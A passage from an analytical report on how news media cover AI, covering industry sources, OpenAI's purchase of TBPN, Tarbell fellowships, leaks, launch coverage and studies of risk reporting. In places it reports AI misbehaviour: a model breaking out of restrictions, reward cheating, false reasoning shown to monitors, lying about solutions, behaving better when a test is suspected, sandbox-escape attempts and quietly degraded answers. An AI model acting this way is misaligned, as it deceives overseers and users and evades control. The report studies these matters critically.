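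It is unknown whether industry's share has grown. The figures in the table double from top to bottom, but two ways of counting the same newspapers give results 14 points apart, and the highest figure comes from three months of a single paper. Measuring a change would require the same count of the same outlets in several years. There is no sign that industry has lost its place as a leading source of AI news.

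The label "industry" is also a poor predictor of what a source will say. A researcher coding sources by type would put Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings in the same category as a product manager's praise. Academic sources are hard to classify because a professor of computer science may also work for a technology company, a problem that *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) takes up.

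In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a May 2024 review of the research, Nielsen concludes that coverage of AI is industry-led and generally positive. Technologists often feel that the press is against them, and Nielsen reports that computer scientists have complained privately about negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots", which he accepts exists. Most of the studies he relies on predate the boom in chatbots, and he notes that early work on British headlines about generative AI found that they swung between promise and imminent danger.

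More recent figures from Denmark are closer to the older pattern. In the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), coders judged 47 per cent of 498 articles positive and 21 per cent negative. However, all the articles were about AI in Danish companies, where a positive tone is more likely than in coverage of topics such as deepfakes or cyberattacks.

### OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

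A company that owns a programme doesn't need to persuade a reporter to use its material. On 2 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it had bought TBPN, the daily talk show that Altman calls his favourite. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote that the show's team would "choose their guests, and make their own editorial decisions", and that the agreement explicitly protected this independence. In the same message, she said TBPN would join OpenAI's Strategy organization and report to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose responsibilities include government relations. The team would also help OpenAI with communications and marketing outside the show.

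Coogan told viewers that "we don't need to run anything through anyone" because the programme airs live. The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, called OpenAI's promises contradictory. They don't strictly contradict each other, because a presenter can do marketing for a company in the afternoon and criticize it on air the next morning, but doing both gives the presenter an obvious reason to go easy on the company. The guarantee also covers only editorial decisions, and an owner usually controls a show's budget and can close it.

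TBPN made about $5 million from advertising in 2025. Reports based on *The Wall Street Journal* disagree about what it expected to make in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* gives a target of $15 million, and The Decoder gives more than $30 million. Neither company disclosed what OpenAI paid for TBPN, but the *Financial Times* put the price in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026). Even $100 million would be twenty times the 2025 revenue, and OpenAI planned to wind the advertising down, so it evidently did not buy the show for its advertising business. That plan left the show dependent on one owner instead of several advertisers, any one of which it could have survived losing.

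By buying the show, OpenAI gained access to its audience. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology, said in an NPR article republished by Michigan Public that the company was trying to control the conversation among industry insiders. She also saw a risk for OpenAI, because viewers may take the show less seriously if they come to see it as a company mouthpiece. Axios suggested that executives of rival companies might stop appearing. OpenAI's partners and investors would then make up more of the guests, even if no one at OpenAI ordered it.

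TBPN's response to the Hugging Face breach shows how hard it is to detect an owner's influence. OpenAI, whose model broke in, had owned the show for about three months when Hays talked about the business opportunities that fear creates. His comments could reflect loyalty to the owner, or the optimism about technology that TBPN was known for well before the sale, in which case he might have said the same thing in 2025. A fair test would compare how the hosts treated OpenAI before and after April 2026, and check whether coverage changed in the same way at a similar show that kept its owner.

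### Investors and advertisers

Companies were funding media long before AI. General Electric sponsored a radio and television series presented by Ronald Reagan in the 1950s, and Microsoft helped launch MSNBC in 1996. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz started a short-lived online magazine called *Future* in 2021 and now has a podcast, *The a16z Show*. A venture firm's podcast can lose money for years and still be worthwhile if it attracts founders or raises the standing of companies the firm has invested in. The hosts of *All-In* get good contacts and real knowledge from their investments, which also give them a financial interest in what governments do about AI.

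Free newsletters depend on advertising. Mass-market ones such as The Rundown AI and TLDR AI sell sponsored slots, often to makers of software their readers might use at work. This can affect the choice of stories even if no sponsor asks for favourable coverage, because the publisher earns more by attracting readers who are likely to buy AI tools, and items about new tools attract them. A long account of a failed alignment test may interest a different audience that advertisers value less.

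Podcast hosts often read the advertisements themselves. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, points out that hosts can charge more for these ads because listeners trust them, and that many independent writers sell their own advertising while covering companies and products. An operation with one employee cannot separate editorial work from advertising sales the way newspapers traditionally did.

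### The Tarbell fellowships

People who worry about AI risk also pay for coverage. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which began in 2022, pays the salaries of early-career reporters and places them in newsrooms for several months or more. Hosts have included Bloomberg, *Time*, NBC News, *The Guardian* and The Verge. This subsidises newsrooms with labour instead of material, giving them a reporter to cover AI at little or no cost.

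Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that manages the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Two other donors, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each gave between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The newspaper links these donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good. Many of the movement's members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

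In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. One of the organizations in the story was the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained privately to NBC. According to Tani, it objected to who had paid for the reporting, not the reporting itself. NBC then added a disclosure of the connection.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that the centre keeps "a strict firewall between our funding and our fellows' editorial output" and never directs assignments or angles. Crosson also accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the journalism without addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at three of the host companies told Tani that the fellows answer to the newsroom's own editors. (Tani's employer, Semafor, had briefly taken a fellow itself and ended the agreement without publishing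 any of the fellow's work.)

The firewall is a good answer to the worry that donors will direct coverage. Nobody in the dispute has produced an instruction from a donor to a fellow, and the NBC story could be accurate whoever paid for it. But a donor who wants more attention to AI risk can get it without giving instructions, by paying for reporters on the subject when newsrooms are short of money and letting them follow the news. NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs, and the programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to sixteen in 2025. Readers can learn from a disclosure that a particular article involves a possible conflict, but not which other subjects the newsroom had nobody to cover.

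The *Washington Examiner* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows to see whether the funding influenced their coverage. It found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. The articles also covered deepfakes, eating disorders, cheating, the energy use of data centres and models that mislead their users. Some were positive about AI, and Tani adds that some were critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Most of these topics have little to do with human extinction, the fear that critics associate with Tarbell's donors.

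The review does not compare the fellows with other reporters. If safety accounted for 30 per cent of the fellows' stories and 27 per cent of those by colleagues on the same beat, the fellows' choice of subjects would be almost ordinary. The grants would still have increased the number of safety stories, because each newsroom would have had an extra person writing them. People who claim that the fellowship distorts coverage tend to conflate this increase with a difference in the subjects fellows choose. Only a difference in subjects would suggest that the fellows approach AI differently from their colleagues.

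For both TBPN and Tarbell, the argument that funding changes content is based on incentives, not measured differences. The incentives are stronger at TBPN, where the team also works on its owner's marketing, than for a Tarbell fellow, who answers to an editor the funder does not control. But the fellows write for general news organizations with far more readers, who may have no reason to suspect outside funding unless the outlet discloses it.

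### Leaks

Employees who talk to reporters without permission also supply cheap information, and they usually want something from the coverage, but the company no longer chooses the subject. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

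The article explains alignment risk in more detail than most general news does. It describes how models trained with rewards can get better at cheating to earn them, including by bypassing safeguards. It also reports sources' claims that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write false reasoning for the people monitoring them. The leak, rather than a launch or system card, gave Mills a news event through which to cover a risk that had been developing for months.

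OpenAI and Anthropic both responded without denying that employees were afraid. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't check the extent of that fear. Mills does not say how many sources were at each company, and some of those who described the debates were outside both companies. If the two companies employed 10,000 people in total, 25 sources would be a quarter of one per cent of the staff, and worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Readers also can't tell how many sources had seen the tests themselves, or whether several were repeating one colleague's account. A regulator would need to respond quite differently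 to models that are "impossible" to control than to models that are "difficult" to control, and without the test results nobody outside the companies can tell which word is accurate. The headline went further than the sources, describing the models as "too powerful to ever release", although some insiders believed the problem was fixable.

Public evidence supports parts of the account. Hubinger wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The day after Coxon's resignation, Fortune (2026) reported that another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, had said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The Hugging Face breach had already shown that an unreleased model could escape its restrictions. This evidence makes the article more credible, but it does not show how many employees share the fear or how the newest models behaved in tests.

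The sources had good reason to withhold their names. A month earlier, two OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had said that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. This is their own account, from an interview with Roose and Newton (2026), *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, but an employee who read it would still have learned that speaking openly might put their job at risk. The people best placed to describe an unreleased model therefore have the strongest reason to speak anonymously, and officials cannot question them or call them as witnesses unless they come forward.

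Insiders' warnings do not always interest officials. In February 2026, after an earlier round of warnings, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that the business and technology worlds were obsessed with the subject but that it "hardly registers in the White House and Congress". Seven months later, Sanders and Hawley took up Coxon's warning within a day, but by then senators also had the Hugging Face breach to investigate.

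## How model launches drive the volume of coverage

AI companies release models so regularly that reporters can plan their coverage, which they can't do for leaks and resignations. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Each release gave reporters a date, a price and test scores. Developers usually publish the system card on the same day, so its findings compete with that news for coverage.

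### From teaser to round-up

Coverage of a model often begins before the public can use it. Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before it released a model of that class for general use. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, security staff spent those months preparing for an onslaught of AI-assisted attacks, while the public wondered what the new models could do. Stories from this period rely heavily on the developer because few outsiders can check its claims.

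Selected customers and reporters may then get early access or a briefing, sometimes under embargo. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), published the day Fable 5 came out, quoted Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, as saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so the model would pass some legitimate scientific and security questions to a weaker one. Readers learned about this safeguard on the first day from the company that designed it.

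The order of topics in a launch announcement suggests their importance, and reporters can adopt or ignore that order. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens by describing how the models, before release, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. It then covers speed and prices. "Safety and alignment" is the sixth of eight headings, although the introduction also has a paragraph on the subject.

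Announcements usually include a table of results on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. These tables are especially convenient information subsidies because they reduce a complicated product to a few numbers and a ranking. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) could report on the first evening that Fable 5.2 had beaten its predecessor by more than 10 per cent on most of 14 benchmarks.

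Outside tests take longer and can change how a new model is judged. Two days after the release, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), posted on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, described tests using honeypots, which are tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 at first seemed to cheat so rarely that peralice wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem, and suspected that the few recorded cases were errors in the grading software. A closer look showed that the model had been lying about its solutions by claiming to use different numbers from those in its code.

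In one honeypot, peralice then added a line telling the model that the task was part of a test of its behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. The result is tentative, as peralice stressed, because it comes from a couple of days' work and a single added line. But a journalist who had asked about Fable 5.2 after the first look would have heard that it was almost unbelievably honest.

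Newsletters and podcasts add interpretation and reaction in the days after a launch. *Behold Mythos!*, a later round-up, included a reversal that came too late for launch-morning stories. Fable 5 had originally given worse answers to some questions about machine-learning research without telling the user. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic quickly changed the model so that it would notify users when it refused such a question or passed it to a weaker model.

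Coverage then falls as new information runs out, unless a breach, a dispute or an official's reaction supplies more. The next launch may arrive before much of this work is finished.

### The size and length of the peak

The best-known rise in AI coverage followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles with AI as a main subject in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. They found very few until 2015. The number rose from about 2016 to a peak in 2019, declined unevenly, then surged in 2023.

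These annual totals suggest that ChatGPT greatly increased coverage, but they don't measure how much coverage its launch produced or how quickly that coverage faded. Other news in 2023 included the release of GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and congressional hearings. Some of those events might not have happened without ChatGPT, so a broad estimate of its effect would include stories about them. An estimate limited to stories about ChatGPT's release would be much smaller.

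There seems to be no published measurement of the peak and decay of coverage around a single model launch, either for ChatGPT or for a more recent release. A simple way to make one would be to count stories each day, subtract the normal level, and fit the remainder to

extra stories on day *t* = *P* × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

where *P* is the number of extra stories on launch day and *h* is the half-life, the number of days the extra coverage takes to halve. Suppose a group of outlets normally publishes 20 AI stories a day, and a launch adds 80 on the first day. With a half-life of one day, there are 40 extra stories on the next day and 20 on the day after, and the launch eventually produces 160. Twelve such launches a year would account for 21 per cent of the group's AI stories. If the half-life were three days, each launch would produce about 388 extra stories, and the share would be 39 per cent.

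These numbers are invented, but they show that launches could dominate the news on the days they happen and still produce a small part of a year's coverage. Supporting the usual claim that launches drive the news agenda therefore requires both the height of the peak and launches' share of the year's coverage.

Real launches are also harder to isolate than the example suggests. Several companies release models, so coverage of one launch may still be falling when the next begins, which makes the normal level of coverage hard to establish. Anthropic also launched Fable 5.2 while it was preparing to go public. BriefTea's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.2 Ahead Of Blockbuster IPO*, a very short summary of a CNBC story, put both events in its headline. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 For Advanced Coding*, a report from the Indian news agency IANS,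 ended with the company's expected valuation and revenue. A count of that week's stories about Anthropic would therefore include some coverage that investor interest would have generated without the launch.

### Two theories of rise and decline

In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs proposed that public attention to domestic problems follows a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". First, a problem exists and worries specialists before most people notice it. Second, a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that society can solve the problem if it tries. Third, enthusiasm weakens as people realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Fourth, interest gradually declines and a newer problem takes its place. Fifth, the old problem gets only occasional bursts of attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments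 created for it continue to operate.

Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this course if it hurt a minority, came from arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and was not exciting enough to hold an audience for long. Voice-cloning fraud meets the first two conditions fairly well, since most people have never been victims and the technology has many useful applications. Alignment risk fits less well. If the fear is that an AI system could kill everyone, the potential victims are not a minority and the subject is not dull.

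Past coverage of other issues gives the theory mixed support. American coverage of AIDS and crime lasted a long time and does not look much like alarm followed by steady decline. But Downs set no time limit for any stage, so a defender can describe persistent coverage as an unusually long second stage. A prediction about AI would be easier to test if it included how far attention should fall and by when.

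The consulting firm Gartner has published its better-known hype cycle since 1995. It follows expectations of a technology, whereas Downs's cycle follows attention to a problem. A breakthrough or demonstration raises expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations", and then the technology's failures lower them to a "trough of disillusionment". Expectations recover as people find practical uses, then settle on a "plateau of productivity". People lose interest because the technology disappoints them, rather than because solving a problem would be expensive, as in Downs's cycle.

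Vicsek and colleagues report that critics regard Gartner's hype cycle as a folk theory. Researchers studying other technologies found repeated peaks of hype, small surges within larger ones, and optimistic and pessimistic stories circulating at the same time. The amount of coverage can also rise or fall without a matching change in how extravagant its language is.

AI coverage partly fits the model. In 2021 and 2022, coverage in the three American newspapers was below its 2019 level, and articles more often described AI as falling short of earlier promises than made grand promises of their own. That resembles a trough, but it was followed by a much larger surge instead of the gentle recovery the model predicts. One could treat generative AI as a new technology with its own cycle, but if anyone can start a new cycle whenever the old one fails to fit, the model will be of little use to an official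 judging whether a wave of attention is about to end.

### The charge that the press hypes AI

People who accuse the press of hype may mean that its coverage is too favourable or that it exaggerates, and an article can do one without the other. Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors reviewed 30 published studies of AI in the news media. According to Nielsen's summary of the review, most of the research found a strong increase in coverage, along with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Nielsen argues that reporters contribute to hype by taking claims about AI's abilities at face value. The review is better evidence of favourable coverage than of exaggeration, because a positive article about hospital scheduling software, for example, might be accurate.

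Vicsek and colleagues used a stricter definition of hype, which requires both rising coverage and language that promises revolutions, breakthroughs or similarly grand effects. They studied 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded whether each article stressed AI's benefits or its costs, whether it used the language of hype or disappointment, and whom it cited.

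Benefits dominated 46 per cent of the articles and costs 37 per cent. Benefits led because of the *Journal*, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles. Benefits dominated 58 per cent of its articles and costs 27 per cent. Costs dominated half of the *Post*'s articles and 43 per cent of the *Times*'s. If each newspaper counted equally, the averages would be about 42 per cent for benefits and 40 per cent for costs. The number of articles taken from a business newspaper could therefore determine whether a researcher finds the American press positive or evenly divided.

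Few of the articles used hype language, and those that did often confined it to a sentence or two connected with someone developing the product. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, while only five mentioned massive job losses. Vicsek and colleagues call the coverage cautious, which fairly describes its language, but readers might wrongly take this to mean that most of the articles were critical.

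Tone varied much more with the people cited:

| People cited in the article | Articles | Benefits dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% |

The researchers counted university scientists as having a stake if they were developing the system under discussion. This matters for launches, when the developer is often the only source who knows the product well. A story's subject may determine both its sources and its tone, so the figures do not show that adding an outside critic would make a story less favourable. Journalists can also supply criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, costs dominated in 38 per cent of those in the *Times* but 7 per cent of those in the *Journal*.

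João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen reached a different kind of conclusion after studying AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo*. They covered June 2020 to September 2023, which included ChatGPT's first ten months. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes their argument that the newspapers did more than amplify hype. Journalists were fascinated by systems such as ChatGPT, but they also described struggles between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and compared AI to nuclear weapons and climate change.

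The articles repeatedly conveyed "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will transform society but nobody knows how. Magalhães thinks this helped large technology companies even when the articles were critical, and that journalists should have given more space to people who advocate radical resistance. Counting positive and negative articles would miss this bias. In Entman's terms, a frame that treats AI's arrival as inevitable removes stopping or refusing the technology from the available remedies and leaves officials to manage the consequences.

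The studies appear to disagree in large part because they cover different periods and outlets and use different definitions. Brause and co-authors reviewed work that largely predates the boom in generative AI, Vicsek and colleagues chose a single year of relatively low coverage, and Magalhães and Smit included the surge after ChatGPT. A business newspaper will make AI look more beneficial than *The Washington Post* does. The finding that benefits dominated in 46 per cent of articles can support both the claim that AI coverage leans positive and the claim that it contains little hype.

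Counting extravagant language is also a weak way to measure exaggeration when the technology is changing quickly, because a claim that seems extravagant one year may be accurate a few years later. Vicsek and colleagues found that the word "superintelligence" was almost absent in 2021–22, and that articles using it tended to criticize unrealistic visions. A prediction at that time that an AI model would soon solve open problems in theoretical physics could well have been counted as hype. By November 2026, a reporter could state as fact that Fable 5.2 had done so. To judge whether coverage exaggerates, researchers have to compare it with what the technology can do at the time, and none of these three pieces of research includes that comparison for the launches of 2025 and 2026.

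Researchers have measured very little about hype in newsletters and podcasts, even though these outlets follow launches closely. Newspapers are easier to study because databases such as ProQuest, which Vicsek and colleagues used, store articles with dates and subject labels. Podcast researchers have to obtain transcripts and decide whether a two-hour conversation counts as one item or twenty. The most enthusiastic newsletters may well hype AI more than newspapers do, but researchers have not established this.

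### The release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released both models on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while only approved organizations can use Mythos. The main safety findings in the system card include:

- **Biological weapons.** Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its second threshold, the point at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.
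- **Misalignment.** Anthropic rated the risk as "low".
- **AI research.** Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI development.
- **Sandbox escapes.** A sandbox is an isolated computer environment. Mythos 5.2 tried to escape from deliberately weakened ones in about 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1.
- **Honesty.** The models were less likely than several predecessors to mislead users or lie about unfinished tasks.
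- **Test awareness.** The models voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models, which made their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.
- **Covert ability.** Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier Claude models at several tests of acting without detection, particularly when the monitor could not see its reasoning. Its absolute performance was still low.

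The table compares five stories that appeared within about a day and is only an illustration. None of the five is an original report from a major American newspaper or broadcaster, and a different selection could give a different result.

| Story | Main emphasis | Safety content |
|---|---|---|
| Gangwar, Android Authority | Benchmarks, speed, price | Misuse safeguards, honesty, sandbox escapes |
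| Deutscher, SiliconANGLE | Benchmarks, science, coding | Misuse safeguards, fewer harmless requests blocked |
| Slashdot, excerpt from TechCrunch | AI speeding up AI research | Test awareness, covert ability |
| Free Press Journal, from IANS | Abilities, price, share sale | Misuse safeguards |
| BriefTea, from CNBC | Speed, price, share sale | Restricted access to Mythos |

Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reported the fall in sandbox escapes and called it "great news", but did not mention test awareness. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a low escape rate in tests may overstate how safely it will behave elsewhere. Gangwar's readers therefore learned of an improvement in alignment without the main reason to doubt it. This coverage fits neither the complaint that journalists ignore alignment nor the complaint that they exaggerate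 catastrophe.

Reporters could find that reason in Anthropic's announcement without searching the system card. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quoted it from the announcement on launch day. TechCrunch, whose report Slashdot excerpted, could also connect it with a recent estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. Four days before the launch, METR had estimated that AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress inside Anthropic. That gave the reporter a story about risk that could include the card's less reassuring findings.

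Specialists took two or three days to examine the evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepted Anthropic's judgement on biological weapons and tentatively accepted the "low" rating for misalignment, but disputed the decision on AI research, citing METR's estimate. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic's investigators had linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. On 12 November, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objected that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A reporter on launch day could have included the 43 per cent figure, but could not have told readers how much safer or more dangerous this awareness made the model.

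The "low" rating for misalignment had a different disadvantage as news, because it had not changed since September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, had raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The price and the benchmark scores, by contrast, were new in November.

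## Which AI risks the news reports, and how often

Stories about a single launch show how reporters choose among a system card's findings, but not how much attention each risk gets over several years. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counts the harms reported by news outlets in 27 countries. The same researchers' six-country study partly overlaps with it but uses the MIT Risk Repository's categories. Both counts run from January 2022 to October 2024, starting eleven months before ChatGPT's release and ending well before the security incidents of 2026.

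### How the researchers counted

Both counts start with GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world. The researchers searched it for about 40 terms, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". They kept only articles from an established list of national news sites, which removed company blogs and press releases. They could not download the full text of most of the remaining articles, because many were behind paywalls or no longer online.

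| Articles remaining after each step | 27 countries | Six countries |
|---|---|---|
| Search of GDELT | 1,218,058 | 921,057 |
| Only national news sites | 235,636 | 178,172 |
| Only sites with a usable rating of political bias | 163,314 | step not used |
| Full text downloaded | 42,853 | 31,252 |
| Describes any effect of AI, good or bad | 32,439 | 20,935 |
| Describes at least one harm | 16,312 | 12,385 |

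For the last two steps, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarize each harm in one sentence and then give each summary a single label. An article about a chatbot that leaks medical records and puts receptionists out of work would produce two summaries and count towards two categories.

Labelling was the weak point of the 27-country study. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 summaries by hand and agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o's average F1 score against their labels was only 0.60. (F1 combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.) Allaham and colleagues therefore reported results only for the six of their twelve broad categories with recall of at least 0.70.

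GPT-4o did better than average on existential risk, with precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.95. The human coders put 38 summaries in that category. The scores imply that the model put about 48 there, including 36 of the coders' 38 and about 12 that did not belong. If it made errors at the same rate in the full set, the published share for existential risk is about a quarter too high. Most of the other published shares are probably somewhat high as well, partly because the model recognized only about 5 of the 97 summaries that the coders judged to describe no harm.

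The prompt printed in the paper's appendix also gives the wrong definition for existential threats, one about unequal access to AI. This looks like a copying error, and the high recall suggests the model could identify the category from its name alone.

The six-country study by Allaham and colleagues used fewer categories, and its classification was much more accurate, with an average F1 of 0.90 on 300 hand-labelled summaries.

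### What the counts found

The table gives the published shares from the 27-country study, along with the same figures as a proportion of every article the researchers downloaded.

| Risk category | Share of articles reporting a harm | Share of all articles downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights (privacy, bias, crime) | 32.9% | 12.5% |
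| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety (abuse images, hate, extremism) | 8.29% | 3.2% |
| Existential | 7.24% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.86% | 0.7% |

Existential risk appears in 7.24 per cent of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm, or about 1,181 articles. Only 38 per cent of the 42,853 downloaded articles reported any harm, so existential risk appears in about 2.8 per cent of the full set. The 2.8 per cent figure is closer to what a person who reads AI news of every kind would encounter.

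Even the 2.8 per cent is a rough measure. The search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system", so some of the downloaded articles probably had little to do with AI, and the share among true AI stories would be higher. But an article counts in full even if it mentions extinction in only one sentence near the end.

Among articles that reported harms, those in Europe and the Middle East mentioned existential risk most often (9.0 per cent in each), compared with 6.7 per cent in North America. Africa had the lowest share. Across all the countries, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 per cent), while left-leaning outlets paid more attention to the environment.

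In the six-country study, 37.3 per cent of American articles that reported a harm included a socioeconomic or environmental one. Misuse appeared in 31.1 per cent, discrimination and toxic content in 20.2 per cent, and failures of AI safety in 20.0 per cent. Misinformation, privacy and over-reliance on AI followed. The American share for misuse was the lowest of the six countries. Misuse was the most common category in Britain, India, Australia and Israel.

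The mix of American outlets may explain some of this. *Forbes*, *Fortune*, Business Insider and CNBC supplied 30 per cent of the American articles, and business reporters have more reason than most to write about jobs and markets.

### What the categories contain

The two studies use the same database and cover the same months, but one reports 7 per cent for existential risk and the other reports 20 per cent for AI safety. Most of the difference comes from their different categories. A reader could reach opposite conclusions about whether alignment is neglected, depending on which figure they used.

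The MIT category for safety covers systems that pursue their own goals, dangerous capabilities, opaque decisions, the welfare of AI systems and unreliability. It includes both a model that deceives its developers and a chatbot that gives a wrong answer because it isn't good enough at the task. Allaham and colleagues report only a total for the whole category. They found that left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about weak or unreliable systems under this heading, while right-leaning outlets wrote about catastrophe and loss of control. The 20 per cent is therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on the share for alignment risk, and the true figure could be far lower.

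The 7.24 per cent is not a reliable lower limit either. The existential category combines misalignment with human extinction in general and with nuclear war after a loss of control. It would leave out a story about a model that cheats on a programming test, because such cheating does not threaten civilization. That story would most likely belong under "system and operational risks", which the researchers dropped because GPT-4o found only about half the cases. They had manually placed 129 summaries in that category, more than three times as many as in the existential one. Neither study therefore measures coverage of alignment risk specifically.

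The 27-country scheme also splits misuse across categories. It counts deepfake fraud as a societal risk, a cyberattack as a legal risk, and instructions for a biological weapon as a matter of content safety, so nobody can work out a total for misuse from the published figures.

The six-country study's misuse category is broader than many readers would expect. At right-leaning American outlets, 43.1 per cent of harm-reporting articles fell into it, the highest share of any political group. Examples include complaints that the government was using AI to "make AI woke" and that models favoured left-wing news sources. Left-leaning outlets had the second-highest share and complained that people were using AI to spread far-right ideas. Whether or not the complaints are justified, these stories fit the MIT definition of misuse, which includes attempts to manipulate public opinion as well as students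 using AI to plagiarize. An official who saw "misuse" near the top of a chart might well picture hackers and fraudsters instead.

Political complaints at right-leaning outlets can't account for much of the American total, because those outlets supplied only 5.8 per cent of the articles. Removing all their misuse stories from the count would lower the American figure from 31.1 to about 28.6 per cent. The problem is serious when comparing left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, because similar percentages can describe quite different worries. A left-leaning outlet's story about "discrimination" might describe a mortgage algorithm that rejects black applicants, while a right-leaning outlet's might describe an image generator that draws the American founders as people of colour.

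### What the samples leave out

Both studies cover only articles in English, which excludes many of the outlets people read in India or South Africa. Neither study includes Latin America. Paywalls excluded more articles, and the researchers downloaded the full text of only 26 per cent of the eligible articles in the larger study and 18 per cent in the smaller one. The sample includes some *New York Times* and *Washington Post* articles but favours free sites.

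The counts exclude newsletters and podcasts, including the specialist ones that cover alignment at length. They describe the free general press, which is only part of what officials and their staff read.

The six-country paper also compares the press with research. Misuse appears in 71 per cent of the documents behind the MIT Risk Repository, and misinformation in 46 per cent. In the American news articles the figures are 31.1 and 19.5 per cent. A document written to list AI risks will naturally mention more of them than a news story about one event, so the lower figures don't show that journalists neglect either risk. Rank is a fairer comparison. Misuse ranked third among the seven categories in the research and second in the news, while misinformation ranked last in the research and higher in the news.

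### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

CARMA, a company that analyses media coverage for the public relations industry, compared 6,006 articles from January to June 2026 with its results for 2025 (Sanchis, 2026, *Perceptions of AI*). Negative articles rose from 13 to 28 per cent of the total, and positive ones fell from 57 to 47 per cent. Risks rose from 28 to 33 per cent of all mentions of opportunities or risks.

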